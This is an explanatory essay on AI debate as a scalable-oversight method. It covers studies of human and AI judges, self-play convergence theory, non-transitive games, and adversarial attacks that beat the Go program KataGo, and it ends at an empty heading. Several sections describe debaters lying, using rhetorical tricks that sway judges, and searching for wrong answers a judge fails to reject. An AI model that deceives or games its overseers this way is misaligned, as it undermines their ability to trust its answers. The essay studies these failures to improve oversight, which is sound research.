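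Real experiments show the same problem with accuracy as a measure. In one comparison in *When does debate help a weak judge*, a judge that heard from a single adviser and always agreed with it would score 60.8% for accuracy because the adviser was usually right, but the adviser would be rewarded just as much for being wrong. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) instead scores a method by how much it favours truth-telling over deception, which is closer to the property that training depends on.

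### Noam Brown's argument about zero-sum games

For a related reason, Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm and now works at OpenAI, has warned against expecting self-play to take language models far beyond human ability, as it did in Go. In a 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said that language models seemed to be following AlphaGo's path. They have learned from human data, by training on internet text, and gained from something like search, by reasoning before they answer. Self-play would be the next step on that path.

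Brown's answer is that Go is a two-player zero-sum game. He said that self-play in such games is guaranteed to converge to minimax play, which is clearly what one wants in Go and chess. Outside two-player zero-sum games, he said, minimax play is a "very defensive policy" and no longer useful. He expected "really weird behavior" from the same kind of self-play in mathematics. For example, two systems rewarded for setting problems that the other fails could both turn to enormous multiplications, and neither would learn any interesting mathematics.

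Debate avoids this argument as stated, because Irving and colleagues deliberately made it a two-player zero-sum game. But Brown also made a point about poker that applies to debate. Developers of poker programs chose minimax play over winning as much as possible from weak players, and self-play produces minimax play. Developers of AI debaters want correct answers, but minimax play in a debate with equal roles guarantees only that no opponent can persuade the judge more than half the time. Whether that guarantee is useful depends on whether the judge ranks the best correct answer above the best wrong one.

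Self-play can work outside zero-sum games, even though success there is not guaranteed. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* tested it in Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game whose objective can be set anywhere from fully cooperative to strictly competitive. Language models played against copies of themselves and then trained on selected games. Their scores rose by a factor of 14 to 17, and when playing with people they scored 2.5 to 6 times higher than the original models. As in Go, the score is calculated from the outcome and does not depend on anyone's opinion. The result suggests that a dependable score may matter more to self-play than whether the game is zero-sum, which makes the objection about judges more serious than the one about game types.

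In the same interview, Brown cited Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, as proof that models can do very well on tasks without an easily verifiable measure of success. This is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that training can't work at all without a fixed score, but it doesn't show whether the reports remain accurate where readers can't check them.

### How judges perform when nobody has trained the debaters

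Irving and colleagues' theorem implies that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. They treated whether people reach that level as an open empirical question. They were particularly concerned about belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Their suggested remedies included majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, and using debate only for questions that people can judge well. If people fall short on some questions, an honest admission that the question is too hard would be harmless, but successful lies "could be disastrous".

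Most studies instruct existing language models to debate and measure how well judges decide. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer. Early results were encouraging. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that people judging debates made fewer errors than people hearing a consultant, and that their confidence matched their accuracy better. The debaters in these experiments could read a text that the judge could not see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text too, so some of the advantage came from debaters quoting useful passages. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) warned that on some questions the best arguments on both sides might be too complex for the judge,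 producing a stalemate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human judges with AI judges weaker than the debaters. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. In all, the experiments produced 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI judges.

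Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a consultant it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Because the debaters had fixed sides, 57.6% is also the share of debates that the truthful side won, so honest debaters won more often than dishonest ones. But people who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, so only the last 8 points or so of the gain suggest that the arguments favoured the truth.

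Results for the AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. With Gemma as judge, the debater arguing for the false statement won slightly more than half the time, so training on its verdicts would on average have rewarded the wrong side. The stronger AI judges probably already had many of the facts, so debate could not help them much.

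Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate when its assigned belief was true, from 91.4% to 93.4%, and less accurate when it was false, from 13.1% to 8.1%. This resembles the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues, although the judges may partly have been following that instruction. Majority voting, one of the suggested remedies, worked well with human judges, whose group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% after a debate. Enlarging AI panels from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the panel shares.

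Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, and a critic run on the same model agreed or disagreed with them. The judge, a weaker model, could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. Debate led to better judgements than consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent criticism.

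In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while rejecting correct answers about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more valuable improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. The critic often gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails. This supports the reply that a judge can reach a sound verdict by checking one small step, at least where such a step exists. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

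Debate can do badly when neither side is right. In an experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, two copies of GPT-5 each proposed an answer. When both answers were wrong, judges were right only 11% of the time, compared with 62% when each side spoke without answering the other. The judge seems to have seen each debater rebut the other's points and concluded that one of them must be right. Go doesn't have this problem, because even a game between two terrible players has a proper winner. Until a debater finds a correct answer, the two sides compete only over which error is more persuasive. This need not ruin training, provided that the correct answer would beat both wrong ones once found.

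Weak judges may also find the adversarial format hard to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. This did better than debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. Cooperation would help a weak judge, but the game would no longer be zero-sum and would lose the guarantee that made self-play attractive.

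Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether style can sway human judges. They produced 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or an attempt to fix the judge's first impression. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side was right or wrong (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single trick had a statistically significant effect.

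Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, which made finding an effect more likely. They also added a trick to one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never used its main defence, which is to point the trick out. Doing so might have made a difference, since the 88 people who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. In self-play, both debaters would also learn the same tricks. If jargon helps a true claim as much as a false one, its effects may largely cancel out, as with the harsh critic in the invented example. The experiment was not designed to find the dangerous tricks, which help false claims more than true ones.

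Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference may come partly from the stories themselves. Among the 242 people who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Directing judges towards evidence they can check might help, though people who reason well may simply be more likely to look at it.

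The debaters in these 2026 studies followed instructions but had not been trained to win. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledged the same limitation in its own experiments but defended them as a sensible first step before using debate for training. Carro and colleagues likewise say that their results concern the average case, because their debaters defended assigned statements. A proposer in training could choose its own answer and, over thousands of debates, search for the wrong answers that a particular judge is least likely to reject.

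## The objection that self-play yields strong players, not optimal ones

Even if the judge were as reliable as the rules of Go, self-play could leave debaters far from optimal play. Training rewards a player for beating the opponents it meets, whereas optimal play guarantees a minimum expected result against every opponent, including ones that training never produces. Game theorists have proved that some methods of learning from repeated play approach optimal play in two-player zero-sum games, but their proofs do not cover a large neural network that trains against the latest version of itself.

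### What fictitious play guarantees

The oldest of these proofs concerns fictitious play, a procedure from 1949 in which each player's move in every round is a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes this as assuming that the opponent uses the same mixed strategy every time and estimating it from their past choices. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium.

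Rock-paper-scissors shows why it matters that the theorem is about averages. If a program responds only to its latest version, and version 1 always plays rock, then version 2 always plays paper, version 3 always plays scissors, and version 4 always plays rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every game, yet each has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. But someone who picks one of the first three versions at random before each game plays an equal mix of the three moves, which nobody can exploit.

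In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play can cycle through the three moves in longer and longer runs. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on.

| Rounds played | Latest run | Rock : paper : scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
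|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 rock | 1 : 0 : 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 paper | 1 : 3 : 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 9 | 5 scissors | 1 : 3 : 5 | 2/9 ≈ 0.22 |
| 16 | 7 rock | 8 : 3 : 5 | 3/16 ≈ 0.19 |
| 25 | 9 paper | 8 : 12 : 5 | 4/25 = 0.16 |
| 36 | 11 scissors | 8 : 12 : 16 | 4/36 ≈ 0.11 |

After nine rounds, for example, an opponent who plays rock beats the average strategy five times in nine and loses three times in nine, a net gain of 2/9 per game. The average keeps improving, but the move the players make in any given round remains fully exploitable.

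In this example, it takes four times as many rounds to halve the exploitability of the average. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at least this fast in every zero-sum game. Wang disproved this with a game in which each player has ten possible moves and halving takes about eight times as many rounds. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then proved that there is no limit to how slow convergence can be, by constructing, for every whole number $k$ from 2 upwards, a game in which halving takes about $2^k$ times as many rounds. With 76 moves per player, the factor is 256. They designed these games to be slow, and many others converge faster. But a debater has far more than 76 possible statements, so we can conclude little about any feasible amount of training from a proof that play eventually converges.

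The theorem also depends on the game being zero-sum, a condition which debate at least meets. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches equilibrium.

### From fictitious play to neural networks

AlphaZero's training differs from fictitious play in three ways. The network plays against its latest version, not the average of all versions so far. Each update moves the network a little towards better play instead of computing an exact best response. Training produces the final network, whereas the theorem is about the average. Averaging the networks' weights does not average their play, so playing the average would require storing every version and drawing one at random before each game.

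Without a theorem, the case for this kind of training rests on experiments. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) studied policy gradient methods, which make moves more likely if they led to good results and which developers often use to train language models. In games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, simple self-play with these methods tends to cycle, diverge or behave chaotically, and it can end with a strategy that is as exploitable as possible. Go avoids part of this problem because it has an optimal strategy without randomness, which a program could in principle settle on.

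Rudolph and colleagues nevertheless found that well-tuned policy gradient methods do well. They did 7,000 training runs on five games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games have millions of distinct situations but are small enough that researchers can compute exploitability exactly. Methods derived from fictitious play and other algorithms with convergence proofs did no better than policy gradient self-play, and usually did worse.

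One of the successful methods, magnetic mirror descent, shows what may stop the cycling. It chooses each new strategy by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}\,q(A) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here $q(A)$ is the value of move $A$, and KL measures how much two strategies differ. The first term favours moves that do well against the current opponent. The second pulls the strategy towards a reference strategy $\rho$, such as choosing every move equally often. The third keeps it close to the previous strategy, so in rock-paper-scissors the program can't jump from always playing rock to always playing paper. With a strong enough pull and small enough steps, it spirals in towards the equal mix.

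This is good evidence that self-play can work without a proof, but Rudolph and colleagues caution against generalising from it. Four of their five games are much alike, and they tested only one method from each rival family. The results also only compare methods with each other, so the least exploitable one could still be far from optimal.

### Non-transitivity and ratings

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play assumes a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones. This can fail in non-transitive games such as rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors loses to rock.

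Elo ratings rest on a similar assumption, since they predict results only from the difference between two players' ratings. Suppose version B wins three games in four against version A, and version C wins three in four against B. If those are the only matches, C's rating will be nearly 400 points above A's, which predicts that C wins nine games in ten against A. If A instead wins three in four against C, training has gone in a circle. A chart that compares each version only with the one before would still rise by about 200 points each time.

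Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a game in which this can go on forever. In the disc game, each player is a point on a disc and beats every point up to half a turn away in one direction. The centre ties with every other point, so it is optimal. A learner that takes small steps to beat its latest self circles the centre and drifts outwards, never reaching it.

Matches between all saved versions would reveal a cycle among them, but not one that includes a player nobody has trained. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the better choice. A rating reflects only the opponents a program has faced, so it can rise without exploitability falling. A program can gain hundreds of points by beating ordinary opponents more often while keeping a flaw that none of them attacks. Attacks on the superhuman Go program KataGo showed this. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information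 Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in large games, researchers usually have to rely on head-to-head results anyway.

### Whether cycles fade as players improve

Go may be much less cyclic than rock-paper-scissors, at least among good players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that most games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. At middle skill levels there are many styles, each good against some and bad against others. Near the top, style matters less and the better player usually wins.

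The middle of the spinning top can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their proof, players place stones on their own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Each player then looks up both numbers in a table and plays to win or lose accordingly. There are more than $2^{1000}$ possible orders, and the table can specify any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of that length. Nobody would play Go like this, but the proof shows that the rules don't prevent cycles.

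To see where cycles occur, they examined nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a three-by-three board. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 players by varying how far a search program looked ahead, including some that tried to lose. They found the most cycles among players of middling skill and few among the best and worst. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in a billion human games, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

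If this holds for debate, self-play should become more dependable as debaters improve. But strong players in a sample can show no cycles and still be exploitable, because the sample may not include anyone who specialises in attacking them. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that cycles may be a bigger problem for learning algorithms than for people. A program rewarded for beating certain opponents may find a strategy that beats them but is otherwise very weak. They mention that human players found exploitable weaknesses in OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 at a high level.

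Some games also lack the spinning-top shape. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their coins among several areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins the most areas wins the game. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so good players must mix more and more divisions, and cycles do not diminish as players improve.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on a version of Blotto with ten coins and three areas, and on a related game called Lotto. They compared it with three methods that train against mixtures of earlier players. Self-play's final player did worst in both games, partly because it was a single player facing whole populations. The group of all players that self-play had produced did slightly better than two of the other methods in Blotto, but still came last in Lotto. As in rock-paper-scissors, the players produced throughout training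 could be more useful together than the final player alone.

Debate probably has something in common with both Go and Blotto. Better knowledge and clearer reasoning should help against any opponent. But a debater limited to 150 words also has to choose which claims to defend in detail, much as a Blotto player divides coins, and the opponent can attack whichever claim is left weak. The resemblance to Blotto is looser if debaters take turns, because a debater can then add support for a claim after the opponent attacks it.

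### The cycle of honesty and lying

Irving and colleagues feared in 2018 that debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies and then find that lying wins again. This cycle could occur even with a perfect judge. In a small game invented to illustrate this, each debater can lie, tell the truth and check the opponent's claims, or tell the truth without checking. A debater who checks beats a liar, and a liar beats an honest debater who does not check. All other pairings are ties. Always checking is optimal because a debater who checks never loses.

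Now suppose that an honest debater skips the check in a share $n$ of debates. Scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1, a liar's average result against this debater is

$$n-(1-n)=2n-1$$

Let $n$ be the fraction of debates in which a debater does not check the opponent's claims. Lying to that debater gives the opponent an advantage only if $n$ exceeds one half, so a debater who has stopped checking in 40% of debates is still playing optimally. If both debaters are honest, every debate is a tie whether they check or not, so training does nothing to preserve the skill, and other changes to the network may erode it. Once $n$ reaches 0.6, the debater's exploitability is 0.2, and if the debater never checks, it is 1. Honest debaters still tie with each other, so this decline does not show in their results.

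A few remaining lies would keep checking worthwhile. If opponents lie in a share $\varepsilon$ of debates, a debater who checks scores $+\varepsilon$ on average, and one who does not scores $-\varepsilon$. Magnetic mirror descent preserves random variation, which could produce these lies. Honest mistakes would also give debaters practice at finding flaws, although deliberate lies may be harder to spot. Among the debate studies discussed here, only *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* checked directly for cycling, and it found no clear cycling when trained debaters played slightly earlier and later versions of each other.

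### Pools of past opponents

A more deliberate remedy is to save earlier versions of the debaters and draw opponents from this pool, a rough form of fictitious play. If a fifth of the pool are liars, a debater who checks in the invented game scores 0.4 points more per debate than one who doesn't, no matter how honest the latest debaters have become.

The pool has to be large enough. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated this with the players they had created for their nine games. Each pool started with the weakest players, and at every step the researchers replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled, but pools above a critical size reached the best strategy in almost all the real games. Pools of every size kept cycling in the disc game, while a pool of one was enough in a game with no cycles.

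A related theorem explains the critical size. Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into groups of similar strength whose members may beat one another in cycles. If the pool contains a whole group, any player that beats everyone in the pool belongs to a stronger group. In a large game, nobody can tell how big a group is without searching the whole game tree.

Irving and colleagues wrote that a pool is "not guaranteed to work and is not always necessary". The first AlphaGo trained against one, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did not. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search, a suitable network design or training on human examples can let a program start high up the spinning top, where there are fewer styles to cover. Language models may have a similar head start in debate, since they have already learned from human text how to argue. A pool of any size contains only the lies that earlier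 debaters discovered, so it can stop debaters from forgetting how to answer those lies but cannot prepare them for a new one.

### Learning when there are too many moves to list

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses another obstacle, the number of things a debater can say. A statement of $n$ bits can take $N=2^n$ forms, and $n$ may be in the hundreds or thousands. Many algorithms with convergence guarantees must consider all $N$ options in every round. The paper instead assumes an oracle, a subroutine that finds the best response to an opponent's past play in a single step.

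Learning is measured here by regret, the difference between what a player earned over $T$ rounds and what the best single fixed choice would have earned in hindsight. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' regret per round shrinks to zero, their average strategies approach equilibrium. An exact oracle does not guarantee this in general. Earlier work showed that even with one, the regret of any efficient algorithm can grow with $\sqrt{N}$, which is about $10^{150}$ for $n=1{,}000$.

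Adding noise solves the problem. The oracle adds a random bonus to each possible statement before choosing, which makes the player harder to predict. Expected regret then grows only as $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. For $n=1{,}000$, $\ln N$ is about 693, so regret per round would fall to 0.01 after roughly seven million rounds, ignoring constant factors. This result also comes from earlier work. Chen and colleagues' new algorithm reduces another kind of regret, which matters mainly in games that are not zero-sum.

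For debate, the difficulty is obtaining the oracle. It would have to find the most effective argument against everything the opponent has tended to say, which is much of what training is supposed to teach. The theorem shows that a debater with this ability could approach equilibrium despite the number of possible statements, but not how to acquire the ability.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5, with a third copy as judge. The debates covered 100 reading-comprehension questions about passages that only the debaters could see. In one version, the debaters saw the judge's probabilities with random errors added. In another, they chose their words with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely ones. Debates with both kinds of noise led to more correct verdicts than debates with neither (one-tailed p = 0.045). This is weak evidence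 because the researchers compared three noisy versions with the same control. The debaters also argued for assigned answers and did not learn from one debate to the next, so the experiment could not test whether repeated play brings them closer to equilibrium.

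## What attacks on superhuman Go programs showed

Irving and colleagues relied more on Go than on any other game when they predicted that self-play would bring debaters close to optimal play. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, but their ratings don't measure how well they would play against an unfamiliar kind of opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such an opponent, which beat the strongest public Go program in almost every game.

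### Training a program to beat KataGo

The target was KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019. It learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Training the version under attack took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman with a search of 128 visits per move, and much stronger than the best human players with 4,096.

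They built an adversarial policy, a player that learns only to beat one fixed opponent and may play badly against everyone else. The method had five parts:

1. **Freeze the victim.** KataGo did not learn during the attack. The researchers could run its network on any position, but the attacker had no access to the network's weights.
2. **Start from random play.** A copy of KataGo might simply have become a slightly better KataGo. A random network was more likely to stumble on unusual weaknesses.
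3. **Play against the victim.** The attacker learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo.
4. **Model the victim's replies during search.** In self-play, a program's search uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's moves. The attacker's search used KataGo's network instead.
5. **Raise the difficulty gradually.** A random network loses every game to a strong program and has little to learn from. The attacker therefore began against an early version of KataGo, then moved on to later versions and finally to the latest one with more and more search.

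The predictions in step 4 were imperfect because they left out KataGo's search. Simulating that search would have multiplied the attacker's computation by the number of visits KataGo used.

The first attacker exploited a flaw in how KataGo ended games. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are doomed. The attacker left doomed stones in KataGo's areas, KataGo passed without removing them, and the attacker then passed too and won on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training for 20.4 GPU days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's average prediction after its last move was a win by about 135 points, when it was about to lose by 86.

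Human players would agree to remove the doomed stones, so this was partly a quirk of the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues closed the loophole by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games of a test match. Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker against the patched program, which won by capturing stones.

### How the cyclic attack works

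In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones do not move. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures all of it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one very large group usually decides the game.

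The second attacker tricks KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring, and then captures it. A Go expert among the researchers described a typical game, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits per move:

1. The attacker opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances is above 90%, and a strong human would also much prefer KataGo's position.
2. At move 20, the attacker starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, meaning that it cannot avoid capture.
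3. KataGo surrounds the small group. Its stones join up end to end, forming a closed ring with the attacker's stones inside.
4. From move 74, the attacker slowly builds a second wall around the outside. After more than 100 moves, the ring is trapped between enemy stones on both sides.
5. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with a simple move and go on to win by a huge margin. It plays elsewhere, and from then on it cannot prevent the capture.

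A player with only a few months of Go experience might have found the move that would have saved KataGo's stones. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The ring shape itself seems to cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues took positions containing a ring and changed one or two stones to break it, while leaving the best moves the same and the score almost unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions completely differently. Wu offered an explanation in an interview on the podcast All Things Go, which the website Go Magic adapted as the article *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He said the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups and fail for groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups are very rare in self-play,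 and the final score corrects the network's errors only in the kinds of position that come up in training, so this error remained.

### The win rates and what they measure

The cyclic attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the rule about passing, at 4,096 visits. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU days, about 14% of KataGo's total. At ten million visits, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

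These results put a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. With a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, the value of the game is 0 if the programs play Black and White equally often. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's average result was 0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946, so its exploitability was at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. At ten million visits, the estimated bound falls to 0.44, but this estimate comes from 50 games and has a wide margin of error.

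More search helps. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing mistake with 1,600 visits, it chose a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But after the attacker trained against versions of KataGo that searched more, its traps took longer to close. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. Wang and colleagues also took five games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to win, but it chose a losing move in all five. Tree search averages the network's own evaluations, so it can miss a capture even after a long search if the network misjudges every position leading to it.

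Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can beat KataGo even though it plays Go badly overall. A novice from their team beat the attacker by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Ratings are misleading when results are non-transitive, as they are here, because KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices can beat the attacker.

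People can use the cyclic attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then played without computer help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on an online Go server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat practically anyone. The expert also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, each running at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against several more programs. The attacker itself, with no further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which almost never lose to people.

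### A replica of AlphaZero, in Go and chess

Timbers and colleagues used a similar method on a replica of AlphaZero, training an opponent whose search drew the victim's replies from the victim's own network. They first tested the method on small games where they could compute exploitability exactly, and it found between 86% and almost 100% of the true value. This check isn't possible in large games, where a failed attack may only mean that the attacker learned badly.

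Timbers and colleagues' attacker learned to beat the Go replica no matter how much the replica searched, although it took longer to find the exploit when the replica searched more. In the later version of their work that Wang and colleagues cite, the attacker won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% at 800 visits. The exploit again relied on end-of-game scoring. The replica passed when its network predicted a certain win, then lost when the game was scored. In one case, further search lowered its estimate to 0.23, but by then the search had visited the passing move so many times that the replica passed anyway. Timbers and colleagues guess that the replica had seen boards like these only at the start of training and had since forgotten that they were losing positions. Irving and colleagues feared this kind of forgetting in debaters.

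In chess, the attacker beat a version of the replica trained for 50,000 steps, but none trained for 100,000 or more. This is weak evidence that chess programs are more robust. Timbers and colleagues think that the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from, a problem that Wang and colleagues solved in Go by starting with weaker opponents. The replica was also much weaker than the original AlphaZero. With search, it could beat the chess program Stockfish at level 5 but not at any higher level.

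### Three attempts to fix the flaw

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU days, after which it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different version of the attack.

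In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. They wanted a program that made no mistakes a human could easily avoid, and that nobody could reliably beat using little computation.

By the end of 2023, KataGo had more than doubled its training on attack positions, which made up a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games. Further training of an earlier attacker still produced new, working cyclic attacks, using as little as 8% of the computing used for the defence. Starting from a less developed attacker, Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack that needs no ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then cannot capture one in return because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attacker uses this to revive a dead group. Training this attack took 6% of the computing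 used to train KataGo.

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker in 18% of its games, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. After each round, KataGo beat the attacker it had just faced in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The final KataGo still often lost to the last attacker, which was trained with 26% as much computing as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had not taken part in the arms race, using less than 5% as much computing as the final KataGo. It did well at low amounts of search but very badly at higher amounts, so the arms race had made KataGo harder to attack.

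The third defence changed the type of neural network. KataGo and most similar programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points on the board. In a comment on the post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might evaluate a group by passing counts of its liberties from stone to stone. This would work in more than 99.9% of cases, but it could count the same liberties twice when the stones formed a ring. To test whether convolution caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a new program with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which can combine information from distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games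 against it at 512 visits. A retrained attacker won most games even when the program used far more search.

| Defence | New attack | Defended program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
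| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic, retrained attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences made attacks harder, and stopping any one fixed attacker took little computing, but none of the defences protected against slightly different attacks. The rings in the new attacks differ in size, position and the stones inside them, and a human would find them all about equally easy to deal with. In the arms race, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as the defence, which limited how many kinds of attack KataGo could learn from.

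Having ruled out convolutional networks as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may explore little, and may settle on a way of judging groups that fails when an opponent builds a ring. They reached this explanation by elimination and allow that the fault may lie with deep learning more generally. Self-play can explain why the flaw went unnoticed for so long, but the defended programs had trained on many rings and still misjudged new ones, which suggests that the networks also generalise poorly from their training examples.

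### Where KataGo stands in 2026

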